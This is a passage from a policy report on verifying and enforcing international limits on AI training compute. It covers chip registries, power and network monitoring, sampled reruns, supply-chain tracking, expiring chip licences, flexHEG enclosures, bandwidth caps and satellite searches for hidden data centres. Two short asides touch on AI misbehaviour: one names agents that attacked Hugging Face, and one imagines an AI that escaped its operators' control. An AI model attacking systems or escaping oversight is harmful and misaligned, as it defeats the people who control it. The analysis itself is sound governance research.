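Chips might also report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. This could show that a chip is still in a region without revealing which building it is in. But anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would first need better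 protection against tampering.

### Power, network traffic and inspectors on site

A registry shows where chips are, and power meters give a rough idea of how they are being used. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 megawatts when busy, so an owner who claims that half of them were off all week cannot explain a constant reading of 100 megawatts. Smaller discrepancies are harder to see. A thousand extra chips add only about one megawatt, and the power used for cooling can change by more than that between a cold night and a hot afternoon. Meters on individual racks would be much more useful than one at the gate.

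Power readings are also poor evidence of the type of work. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the readings could reliably distinguish permitted from forbidden work if a state were trying to deceive inspectors. The state could, for example, run useless calculations to disguise its pattern of power use. The method might work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could record the power pattern of each known workload and compare later readings with it.

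Network traffic can also help show whether chips are training a model, because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, a full exchange moves about a terabyte, while a page of text from a chatbot takes a few kilobytes. If a site's links to the outside carry only text-sized traffic, the site is probably not part of a large training run spread over several buildings. To check for a run inside a single building, inspectors would need to tap the links between its chips.

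Both sides have to be able to trust the taps. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a draft design by the researcher Cankaya, assumes that rivals could accept physical inspection but probably not each other's chips. The design uses optical splitters, which send a copy of the light in one fibre down a second. A splitter does no computing, so it has few places to hide malicious code.

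Inspectors have to confirm that the taps cover every cable, that the seals are unbroken and that nobody has installed a second network. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. But inspectors cannot tell which model a rack of servers is training just by looking at it.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

Inspectors can find out what the chips computed by repeating some of the work. Yonadav Shavit proposed the best-known version in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's design, a chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer keeps a training transcript, a record of the data, code and settings detailed enough for someone else to repeat the run.

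Inspectors choose chips at random from the registry, check that nobody has tampered with them, and read the snapshots. The developer then has to show which declared run produced each snapshot. To test that answer, inspectors take the model as it stood at one point in the transcript, repeat the next stretch of training, and compare the result with what the developer recorded.

A **cryptographic commitment** prevents the developer from rewriting the record undetected after learning which parts the inspectors will test. It is a short string computed from a file. The string reveals nothing useful about the file's contents, but changing the file would almost certainly change the string. The developer hands over the string when the work is done, and the file only if the inspectors choose it. The inspectors then recompute the string from the file, and a mismatch shows that the file was changed.

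Suppose a cluster of 100,000 H100s logs its work in one-minute segments, which makes 43,200 segments in 30 days. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about seven hours, or roughly 1% of them, and the owner records those minutes as permitted work. If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors rerun n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

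If 1% of the entries in a log are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A log ten times as long would need no more checks if the false share were still 1%. But a fixed amount of forbidden work is a smaller share of a larger log, so the number of checks needed increases with the number of chips.

| H100s covered by the log | Share of 30 days' work needed for 10²⁴ FLOP | Random checks for a 95% chance |
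|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.96% | 310 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.096% | 3,100 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0096% | 31,000 |

The timing of the checks also matters. If inspectors did all 300 at the end of the month, they might find the run weeks after it ended. If they did ten a day and the run took place within a single day, they would have about a 97% chance of sampling one of its segments that day. The violator could avoid this by spreading the run thinly over the month, but would still have a 95% chance of being caught by the end of the month.

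Large violations are much easier to catch this way. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the danger level assumed in earlier examples, would occupy the same cluster for 145 days. Almost every segment would be false, so the first few checks would expose it. A violator would do better to leave the run out of the log.

The 95% figure assumes that the log is complete. If the owner logs 99,000 chips honestly and omits the other 1,000, rerunning logged segments will never reveal the omission, and the omitted chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Shavit's snapshots help because inspectors sample chips rather than log entries. If all 1,000 omitted chips were in the registry and held a snapshot from the secret run, a random sample of 300 chips would again have a 95% chance of including one of them. If the chips were also missing from the registry, inspectors would have to find them by searching for hidden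 facilities.

The figure also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If it did so only 80% of the time, the chance of detection would fall to 91%. Honest segments can also fail to match their reruns, because chips do not always add long lists of numbers in the same order and small rounding differences build up. If one honest segment in a thousand failed to match, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. Inspectors could accept small differences, but a developer could try to hide something within the tolerance.

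Reruns also take time. A centre with 1,000 chips needs about 100 minutes to repeat one minute of work by 100,000 chips, so rerunning 300 one-minute segments would take three weeks. Shorter segments would be quicker to check, but the developer would have to save the model's state more often. Saving a terabyte every minute would already produce 43,000 terabytes of records a month.

People would have to select and read the chips, and Shavit estimated in 2023 that this would need about 232 inspectors. That is manageable, and somewhat fewer than the IAEA has, but the world's stock of AI chips has grown a lot since then.

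### Six layers of evidence

No single check is reliable enough when one successful violation could be irreversible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The scheme covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so it would not catch the smallest violations of the MIRI draft.

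They divide the task into four questions. Did the declared work happen as claimed? Do the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require? Does the declared work account for all use of known data centres? Is anyone hiding other chips? Rerunning samples mainly answers the first question. Answering the third depends on what they call compute accounting, which compares the declared work with the total the chips could have done.

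| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness | What can compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip's own record of its code and data | The supplier or owner may have tampered with the chip | Taps and sensors outside the chip |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Power readings, which also reflect work inside one server |
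| Analogue sensors and reruns | Whether declared work is reproducible and explains the power used | A developer may fake work that passes a partial rerun | Chip records and taps |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Technical records |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well | Technical records and whistleblowers |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted messages | Other parties cannot easily check it | Open inspection of the suspected site |

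The last column is an inference from the strengths and weaknesses that Baker and colleagues list. Combining equipment with people is probably most useful, because each can catch what the other misses. An engineer who knows that one hall is missing from the log can reveal an omission that reruns would never find. If a government fills a secret project with loyal staff, it still has to explain its electricity use.

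Adding layers reduces the risk quickly only if they fail independently. Suppose taps and sensors each miss a violation 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. But both rely on secure computers to analyse the evidence. If they share a computer and there is a 10% chance that the violator has compromised it, both miss the violation about 18% of the time. Using separate teams and equipment would cost more but reduce this risk.

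### Tracking chips from the factory

To judge whether a registry is complete, inspectors need an independent count of the chips that exist. The supply chain is the best place to get one because few companies control its key steps. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

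Inspectors at those factories could record each chip as it leaves the production line and follow it through testing, packaging and delivery. They could also compare the counts at different stages. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so a packager that received five million stacks for H100s could make at most one million H100s. If it reported 900,000, inspectors would ask to see the 500,000 unused stacks.

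Checking declared chips is easier than nuclear accounting in one respect, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers and an honest count can be exact. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, much of it in solution, and a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg, ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. The chip count needs to be exact because 3,000 H100s missing from a shipment of 500,000 could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days.

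Tracking chips has advantages over looking for data centres because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so many modest buildings could replace a large one. Scher and Thiergart would monitor both but expect chips to be the more reliable target. If a chip factory refused inspection, the other parties could refuse to sell it equipment. In the worst case, the parties could halt production of new chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider feasible because there are so few suppliers.

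Monitoring the narrow supply chain would leave two important gaps. It would miss chips sold before the agreement. Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to a particular company, so inspectors would need sales records and visits to find the rest. Inspectors who watched only TSMC and ASML would also miss the fairly advanced chips that the Chinese firm SMIC has made with older lithography machines. China would have to let inspectors into its own factories, and export controls give it a strong reason to build more of them.

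### What exists and how long the rest would take

The parties could start with inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes, which governments already know how to run. Scher and Thiergart argue that access to buildings can often substitute for missing technology, but they say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Harack, Trager and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They think a few years of serious work could make rules on data centres verifiable, even if rivals can train models across scattered sites and use AI for military secrets.

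| Component | State of development | Authors' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, cameras and inspectors | Ready if governments grant access | Immediate, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness | Little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Confidential computing, which runs code on data that remains hidden | Built into some leading chips | Wide use could come quickly, according to Harack and colleagues |
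| Devices outside the chip, such as network taps | Designs that need testing | Possibly several months, according to Harack and colleagues; under two years for one version, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| New security features inside chips | Proposals | Several years to reach a meaningful share of chips, according to Harack and colleagues |
| Complete system, with a data centre that rivals jointly secure | Not built | A few years, according to Harack and colleagues |

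Harack and colleagues offer two designs for the complete system, one using confidential computing and the other using commitment devices in the network equipment. In both, a jointly secured data centre checks the committed files. The parties could run both designs at once, so that a flaw in a manufacturer's chips would not also disable the network devices. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state, so the network design may be safer even though it needs more research.

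The estimates count from the start of a serious effort, not from the publication date. The shortest, several months, is for individual devices, not for thousands of installations that a hostile engineer has tried to defeat. Baker and colleagues believe that a violator could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Negotiators should probably plan to rely heavily on inspectors for at least two years.

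*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes using network taps to capture evidence and analysing random samples of it in rooms with no outside connection. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes tools for checking narrow claims, such as whether a company is running a model that passed certain tests. Amodo still needs governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

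On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which treats oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Going by the names, oversight would include inspectors and interviews, proof would include commitments and reruns, and infrastructure would include network taps and secured buildings. The researchers say that the methods vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

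That work would be more credible if both countries took part. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the US-China AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. A joint test on an ordinary cluster would be a good start, in which one team tries to hide a small training run and the other tries to find it. As for Sacks's objection, Harack and colleagues agree that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computations. They expect that five years of serious effort would change this, and Sacks gave no technical reason to think they are wrong.

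### Inspections that reveal too much

A state can refuse an inspection because it would work, so better equipment may not be enough. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman make this argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state will accept an agreement only if it can see enough to catch cheating, and its rival will accept only if what it has to show does not leave it dangerously exposed. When catching cheating requires more openness than the rival can safely allow, no level of inspection suits both, even if both would prefer to stop arming.

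In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection mission in Iraq, set up after the 1991 Gulf War, to listen to Iraqi military communications. American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq a few weeks earlier, and Iraq never let the mission return. A government that reads this history will want to know who employs the inspectors and where their data goes.

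The most obvious danger of inspecting AI data centres is theft. Someone who copies a model's weights has the whole model, whereas an inspector who sees a missile still cannot build one. A data centre's records may also reveal training methods or military plans. The side with the better models has more to lose from this, so the same inspection rules can put it at greater risk.

Technical proposals try to verify claims without exposing the evidence behind them. Lawfare describes methods that let one party run agreed code on private data and show the other that the result is valid without revealing the data. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University makes a similar case from the Chinese side in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, arguing that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

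Reruns in a jointly secured centre could follow the same principle. If the centre had no outside connection and released only "pass" or "fail" for each segment, rerunning 300 segments would reveal at most 300 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits. Arms inspectors used a cruder version of this idea under New START, when they counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape.

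The official output is therefore unlikely to leak a model. The greater risk is that somebody smuggles out a disk or installs a device that records more than it should. Harack and colleagues want both parties to examine the equipment and then monitor it continuously. They prefer simpler devices that older factories can make, because nobody can fully check the structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A jointly secured centre would still be an exceptionally attractive target, because every party's secrets would pass through it.

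Waiting before a check can make the information less sensitive, but it uses up breakout time. In the earlier example with 100,000 chips, the parties could take up to 80 days to detect a run and still have 65 days to decide and act. A 30-day delay would leave them 50 days to detect it. Only checks on old military plans or finished products could safely wait that long.

None of these methods hides where the data centres are. A rival could use a registry to choose targets for an attack, although satellites can already see the largest sites. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, and researching sealed, monitored data centres in containers that armies could move to undisclosed places. Armies would feel safer with these containers, but a forbidden run inside one would be harder to stop by force.

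*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with certain preparations, checking AI chips would be no harder than tasks that nuclear inspectors have managed. It recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps the parties can close quickly once they have the political will. This approach suits low-risk claims such as chip counts, where an early mistake would do little harm. It would be a poor basis for letting a rival keep hundreds of thousands of chips running, because a violator could complete a violation before the others closed the gaps.

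## Building limits into chips and data centres

Inspectors who find a forbidden training run still have to get somebody to stop it. In the earlier example, deciding and acting took 65 days, which was too long to stop a run on a cluster of 250,000 H100s. The parties could instead build limits into the chips and data centres so that a forbidden run fails or takes years. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. It discourages a violation by making it unlikely to succeed, whereas deterrence by punishment relies on penalties imposed afterwards.

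Denial, or making a violation less likely to succeed, matters more when success can't be reversed. Suppose a state values a successful breakout at 100, and the other parties can impose a penalty of 10 if it fails but none if it succeeds. An attempt is worthwhile for the state, on average, whenever the chance of success is above about 9%. Doubling the penalty raises that threshold only to about 17%. If better hardware cuts the chance of success to 5%, an attempt isn't worthwhile even with the smaller penalty.

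Denial can also work against actors that threats don't deter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of terrorist groups that are indifferent to punishment and states strong enough to resist it.

### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence. Petrie (2024) describes a simple version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. The regulator issues a licence, which is a small file signed with a secret key. It allows one particular chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip checks the signature, confirms that nobody has used the licence before, and counts down the cycles as it works. At zero it halts until it receives another licence. The sample licence in the design allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about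 a week's work for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

The design uses expiring licences because an owner could block a command to stop. Blocking messages doesn't renew a licence, so the chip eventually shuts down if the regulator does nothing. Under ordinary enforcement, a violator can keep training while a council is deadlocked. If renewal needs the other members' consent, the violator's chips shut down when their licences expire, even if the council is still deadlocked.

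Petrie thought in 2024 that an update to firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could bring licensing to some existing chips within a year. Public documents suggested that the H100 had the necessary security features. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that many chips already in use lack the firmware needed to add licensing, so the gap will last until those chips are no longer used.

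A later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each new chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes such off-switches as plausible but without a working prototype.

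### What a 30-day licence allows

Suppose every chip needs a new licence every 30 days, and a state expels the inspectors just after a renewal. The state can then make full use of its chips for at most 30 more days, provided it has no spare licences. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. The table uses the same training speed and assumed danger level (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) as the earlier examples.

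| H100s | Work possible in 30 days | Share of the danger level | Time needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2% | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 21% | 145 days |
| 250,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 52% | 58 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 207% | 14 days |

The licences would stop the cluster of 250,000 chips about halfway through its training. A cluster of more than about 480,000 chips would finish before the licences expired, and so would one of about 190,000 if it could use the faster 8-bit training that Scher and colleagues assume. Weekly licences would let 250,000 chips complete only 12% of the training. No practical licence would keep a large cluster within the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because 100,000 chips pass it in seven hours. Licensing can therefore protect only the safety margin above that limit.

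Licences should expire on staggered dates. If they all expire on the same day, a state that wants to leave the agreement will do so the day after renewal. If chips have 30-day licences and a thirtieth of them renew each day, the average chip has about 15 days left whenever the state leaves, which halves the work the state can do with its chips after leaving.

Licences also help against a state that stays in the agreement and cheats. In the earlier example, the response to a run on 250,000 chips came three weeks too late. If a party that noticed the run on day 14 could immediately refuse to renew the licences, the last chip would stop by day 44, two weeks before the run finished.

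After the licences expire, the state still has the chips, and its engineers can try to break the locks for as long as they like. Ansari argues that such hardware only needs to make tampering evident, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. That is reasonable while inspectors can visit, but once a state expels them, nobody can see a broken seal, so the locks have to hold until the other parties can respond. No one has shown that any chip could withstand months of attack by a major power's laboratories.

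### Chips that enforce a rule

When an AI chip's licence expires, the chip stops running everything, whether that is a hospital's software or a forbidden training run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to distinguish between the two. The design, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, called the "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can count the compute used to train a model and block any step that would push the total over a limit. If the enclosure detects tampering, it erases the chip's secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

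A flexHEG rule would stay in force after inspectors left. A chip with three weeks left on a simple licence will do any work its owner wants until the licence expires, while a flexHEG chip would block a forbidden training run on the first day. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips stop working unless they receive a firmware update about every three months. That interval would be far too long for a simple licence if the violator had 250,000 chips, but it is less worrying with flexHEG because the limit on training applies throughout.

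The guarantee processor can monitor a computation but cannot detect its purpose, such as whether a user is searching for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. It also cannot track a model once its weights leave the protected chips. The parties could require large models to stay encrypted and run only on approved devices, which would also make stolen models less useful.

Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible but expect very strong physical security to take several years. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites a slower estimate for counting compute inside new chips, with 18 months to four years of development and then four more years before enough chips have the feature.

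The slower schedule would be a serious problem. If compute requirements keep falling threefold a year, the danger level in the example will be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after five and a half years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach that in about eight hours, so even a one-day licence would last too long. A rule inside the chip could still work if the parties kept lowering its limit, but it would restrict more and more harmless work. The version that fits existing chips therefore deserves priority, even if its security is weaker at first.

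### Caps on the links between chips

Slow links between groups of chips can prevent a large training run without anyone reading the code. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group. The link to the outside can carry text to and from users but is too slow for the constant updates that training across groups needs. On its own, a group of 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to pass 10²⁴ FLOP and about 310 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶.

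One proposal that Ansari discusses would cap traffic outside an authorised group at one gigabyte per second. A full exchange of updates for a model with a trillion weights would then take about 17 minutes. That would make training impractical if it needs an exchange every few seconds, but would lengthen the run by less than a third if a new method needs only one an hour. Start-ups have already trained models with up to ten billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the trend makes any fixed cap less effective.

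Ansari considers caps built into chips speculative, but limits in the surrounding network equipment achievable in the near term. Nobody seems to have worked out which cap would stop frontier training while leaving scientific computing usable. A cap also does little to stop people from running a dangerous model that already exists, because the system is designed to let groups of chips run models.

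### Sites whose power can be cut

Some limits need no new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if chips are concentrated in monitored sites, an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. They treat complete shutdown as the reliable fallback if monitoring leaves doubts. At 100,000 chips per site, the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would fill about 200 sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offering them computing over the internet instead, so that fewer chips are scattered.

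A power switch would stop a company that broke the rules, and might stop an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, but the host government could expel the inspectors and turn the power back on. The parties could put some clusters in third countries, but neither the United States nor China is likely to keep its most important computers abroad.

| Mechanism | What it would prevent | What happens if inspectors are expelled | Maturity |
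|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Continued use without renewed consent | Chips run until their licences expire | No working prototype, according to Ansari; a firmware version within a year, in Petrie's 2024 estimate |
| FlexHEG rules | Training above a set limit | The rule holds unless the state defeats the enclosure | Under two years for one version, according to Scher and Thiergart; several years for strong security, according to Petrie and colleagues |
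| Bandwidth caps | Large groups of chips training one model | Caps inside chips may hold; the state can replace outside equipment | Speculative inside chips, near-term outside them, according to Ansari |
| Power shut-off | Any use of a site by its operator | The state can restore power | Ordinary electrical equipment |

### Laws and products in 2025 and 2026

Of the four drafts with numerical thresholds, three include kill switches and three include bandwidth limits, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Only the draft by Al Ramiah and colleagues includes offline licensing. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that enforcement hardware still exists mostly as policy proposals, without designs engineers could build.

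Commercial chips provide a little evidence about built-in limits. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model. A chip company could make the same mistake with limits required by a treaty.

The Chip Security Act, the American bill closest to passing, covers only the location of chips. It would require exported advanced chips to have location tracking or inventory monitoring. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. The text quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill may not be read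 as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Read literally, this means only that the bill doesn't require such features, so a company could still add them, although the Fund describes it as a ban.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, plans a bill for 2027 that would go further. Advanced processors would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). If passed, the bill could create the first large market for licensing hardware, but the United States alone would control it.

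### Who holds the keys

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the security of its H20 chips. They cited unnamed American experts who said the company could track its chips and disable them remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Whether or not the claim was true, the summons shows how Beijing would probably react to a system whose keys Washington held. Ansari considers this objection more serious than the technical ones, because whoever can switch off another country's chips has leverage over its whole economy.

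The United States and China could each hold a signing key, with both signatures needed for every licence. Either could then stop a violation by the other without waiting for a vote, but it could also shut down the other's data centres over a tariff dispute, at the risk of losing its own in return. Licences could also lapse through a fault or a quarrel. If each government had a 1% chance of missing each monthly renewal, at least one wrongful shut-off would happen in about 21% of years.

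An international body could hold a third key, and any two of the three key holders could then sign a licence. At the same failure rate, wrongful shut-offs would happen in about 0.4% of years. But a violator would always sign its own licences, so it would need only the body's signature to keep training. A sensible compromise would require both governments' signatures for clusters large enough for a dangerous run, and any two signatures for smaller clusters. Ansari found no prototype of a system in which several parties must approve a training run, and no settled answer to what happens when one of them doesn't respond.

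Shared licence keys would achieve little if a manufacturer could replace the firmware on its own. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and that the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. Inspectors would also examine perhaps one in every thousand finished devices, which would give them a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and near certainty of finding at least one of 10,000.

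### Wrongful shut-offs and lost sovereignty

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute could be badly abused. A government that controls licences could withhold them from a company that criticised it, or use them to extract concessions from a small country that makes no chips. Rules that apply to every owner are harder to misuse than decisions about individual licences. The agreement could therefore list the grounds for refusing a licence and require the authority to publish each refusal.

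Chips could also fall back on a baseline set of permitted uses, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. An expired chip might still work in a very small cluster or run approved models. Nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline later, so if an approved model turned out to be dangerous, its approval would be close to permanent. An agreement meant to prevent irreversible harm should therefore keep the baseline narrow.

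Slowing unlicensed chips down may be better than stopping them. In a version of offline licensing from the research organisation RAND, a chip without a licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. Small, essential programs could keep running, but a training run that takes 250,000 chips 58 days at full speed would take nearly 16 years.

Under **binding commitments**, a state would lock its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, without giving any outsider a way to switch them off. The chips would prove to the other parties that the rule was in place. If the commitments lasted two years and each state had to renew six months before the end, a refusal would give the others six months' warning. Rivals might accept this more easily than shared keys. But a rule locked in for two years may be out of date after one, so the limit would have to fall automatically.

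### The incentive to build chips without limits

Most buyers would prefer a chip that no foreign government can restrict. If only American chips had limits, Chinese manufacturers would gain customers and more reason to expand. All the main producers would therefore have to adopt the limits together and allow inspections of their factories.

A state with its own chip factories could still leave the agreement by making unrestricted chips again. Petrie and colleagues accept this but expect such an exit to be gradual. That is an important improvement, because a state whose chips all have working limits would have to manufacture replacements before it could start a forbidden run. Until older chips without limits wear out or come under control, however, a violator would use those instead.

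In a simple model that Petrie and colleagues also offer, the agreement is stable if a defector has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and states value dominance at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. At those limits, defecting is worth about as much as staying (0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01 times the value), if losing and catastrophe both count as zero. A leader who valued dominance at twice the existing balance would have a clear reason to defect. Better denial makes the agreement more stable by lowering a defector's chance of winning.

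### AI agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes building limits into the AI agents that governments use. These agents would obey their government except when an instruction would breach a designated treaty. If an official told such an agent to prepare a training run above the legal limit, it would refuse. The states would agree on the treaty text, and the agents would interpret it under the usual international rules or special ones written into the treaty. A tribunal might settle disputes.

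The proposal is attractive because a state could show that its agents were bound by the treaty without revealing everything it asked them to do. The same agents could follow other treaties, including the laws of war. The proposal does not cover agents deployed by private companies, and it leaves open whether the approach is technically feasible. It recommends that international law attribute the agents' actions to the states that deploy them, so that a government cannot blame its software for a breach.

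Scher and Thiergart think that developers could probably build such behaviour into current systems after a few years of work, but that doing so for much more capable systems may be extremely difficult. This is a serious objection, because the agreement is meant to guard against very capable systems. The behaviour of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face is not encouraging either.

A government could also keep a second set of agents without the restriction, or have human engineers do the forbidden work. The other parties would need to verify which agents were running on which chips, so they would still depend on the hardware and inspections that the proposal was supposed to make less intrusive. Treaty-following agents could still make a secret project slower and harder to staff, especially if AI systems come to do most of the research.

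## Finding undeclared computing capacity

Registries, inspections and chip locks work only on chips that the other parties know about. A state could declare 90% of its chips, pass every inspection and train a forbidden model on the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into three tasks: keeping declared chips within the rules, keeping track of new chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. They concluded that as a violation comes to need fewer chips, the search for hidden chips would fail first. Inspectors can watch a known chip however small its cluster is, and new chips should stay trackable for years because chip factories will remain large. But a smaller hidden cluster looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more buildings it could be mistaken for.

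If the parties track every new chip from the factory, they mainly need to search for undeclared chips once, when the agreement begins. But *The Closing Window* warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips first, that smuggled chips leave few records, and that armies may refuse to open sites where they keep chips. Long negotiations could therefore increase the number of hidden chips. Governments that want to keep the option of an agreement should start recording chip sales before they start bargaining.

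### What satellites and power records reveal

To find data centres in satellite images, analysts look mostly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which is unusual for a site whose computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. Below 10 megawatts, the cooling equipment becomes ordinary, as shown in the table, which combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the estimates they cite of how many data centres exist.

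| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | What the site could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 other data centres; cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Roughly 1,300–30,000 data centres; hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 data centres; millions of other businesses |

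The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from a program, written by Joshua Clymer, that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test can't show where in that range the program starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure is based on this one analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

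The limit is also set in power, so more computing capacity fits under it as newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts for its computers. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts in 2028. At the 2028 ratio, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the figure in the table.

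Searches of this kind have so far concentrated on big sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the buildings housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that sites below 100 megawatts attract less reporting and could add up to a lot of computing. Epoch AI also says that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using the computers inside.

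Electricity records offer a second clue, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night while most businesses do not. But a wide search could produce more false alarms than inspectors could visit. If software wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites, a search of 30,000 sites would produce a manageable 300 false alarms, while a search of two million would produce 20,000. A state could also defeat the method by generating its own power or telling its utilities not to share their records.

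Other methods help mainly once someone suspects a site. Drones take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to enter the airspace. Ground sensors can detect vibration from cooling equipment in an underground site if someone places them nearby. Intercepting communications reveals little about a training run in a single building, because the heavy data traffic stays inside.

### How large a cluster could a state hide?

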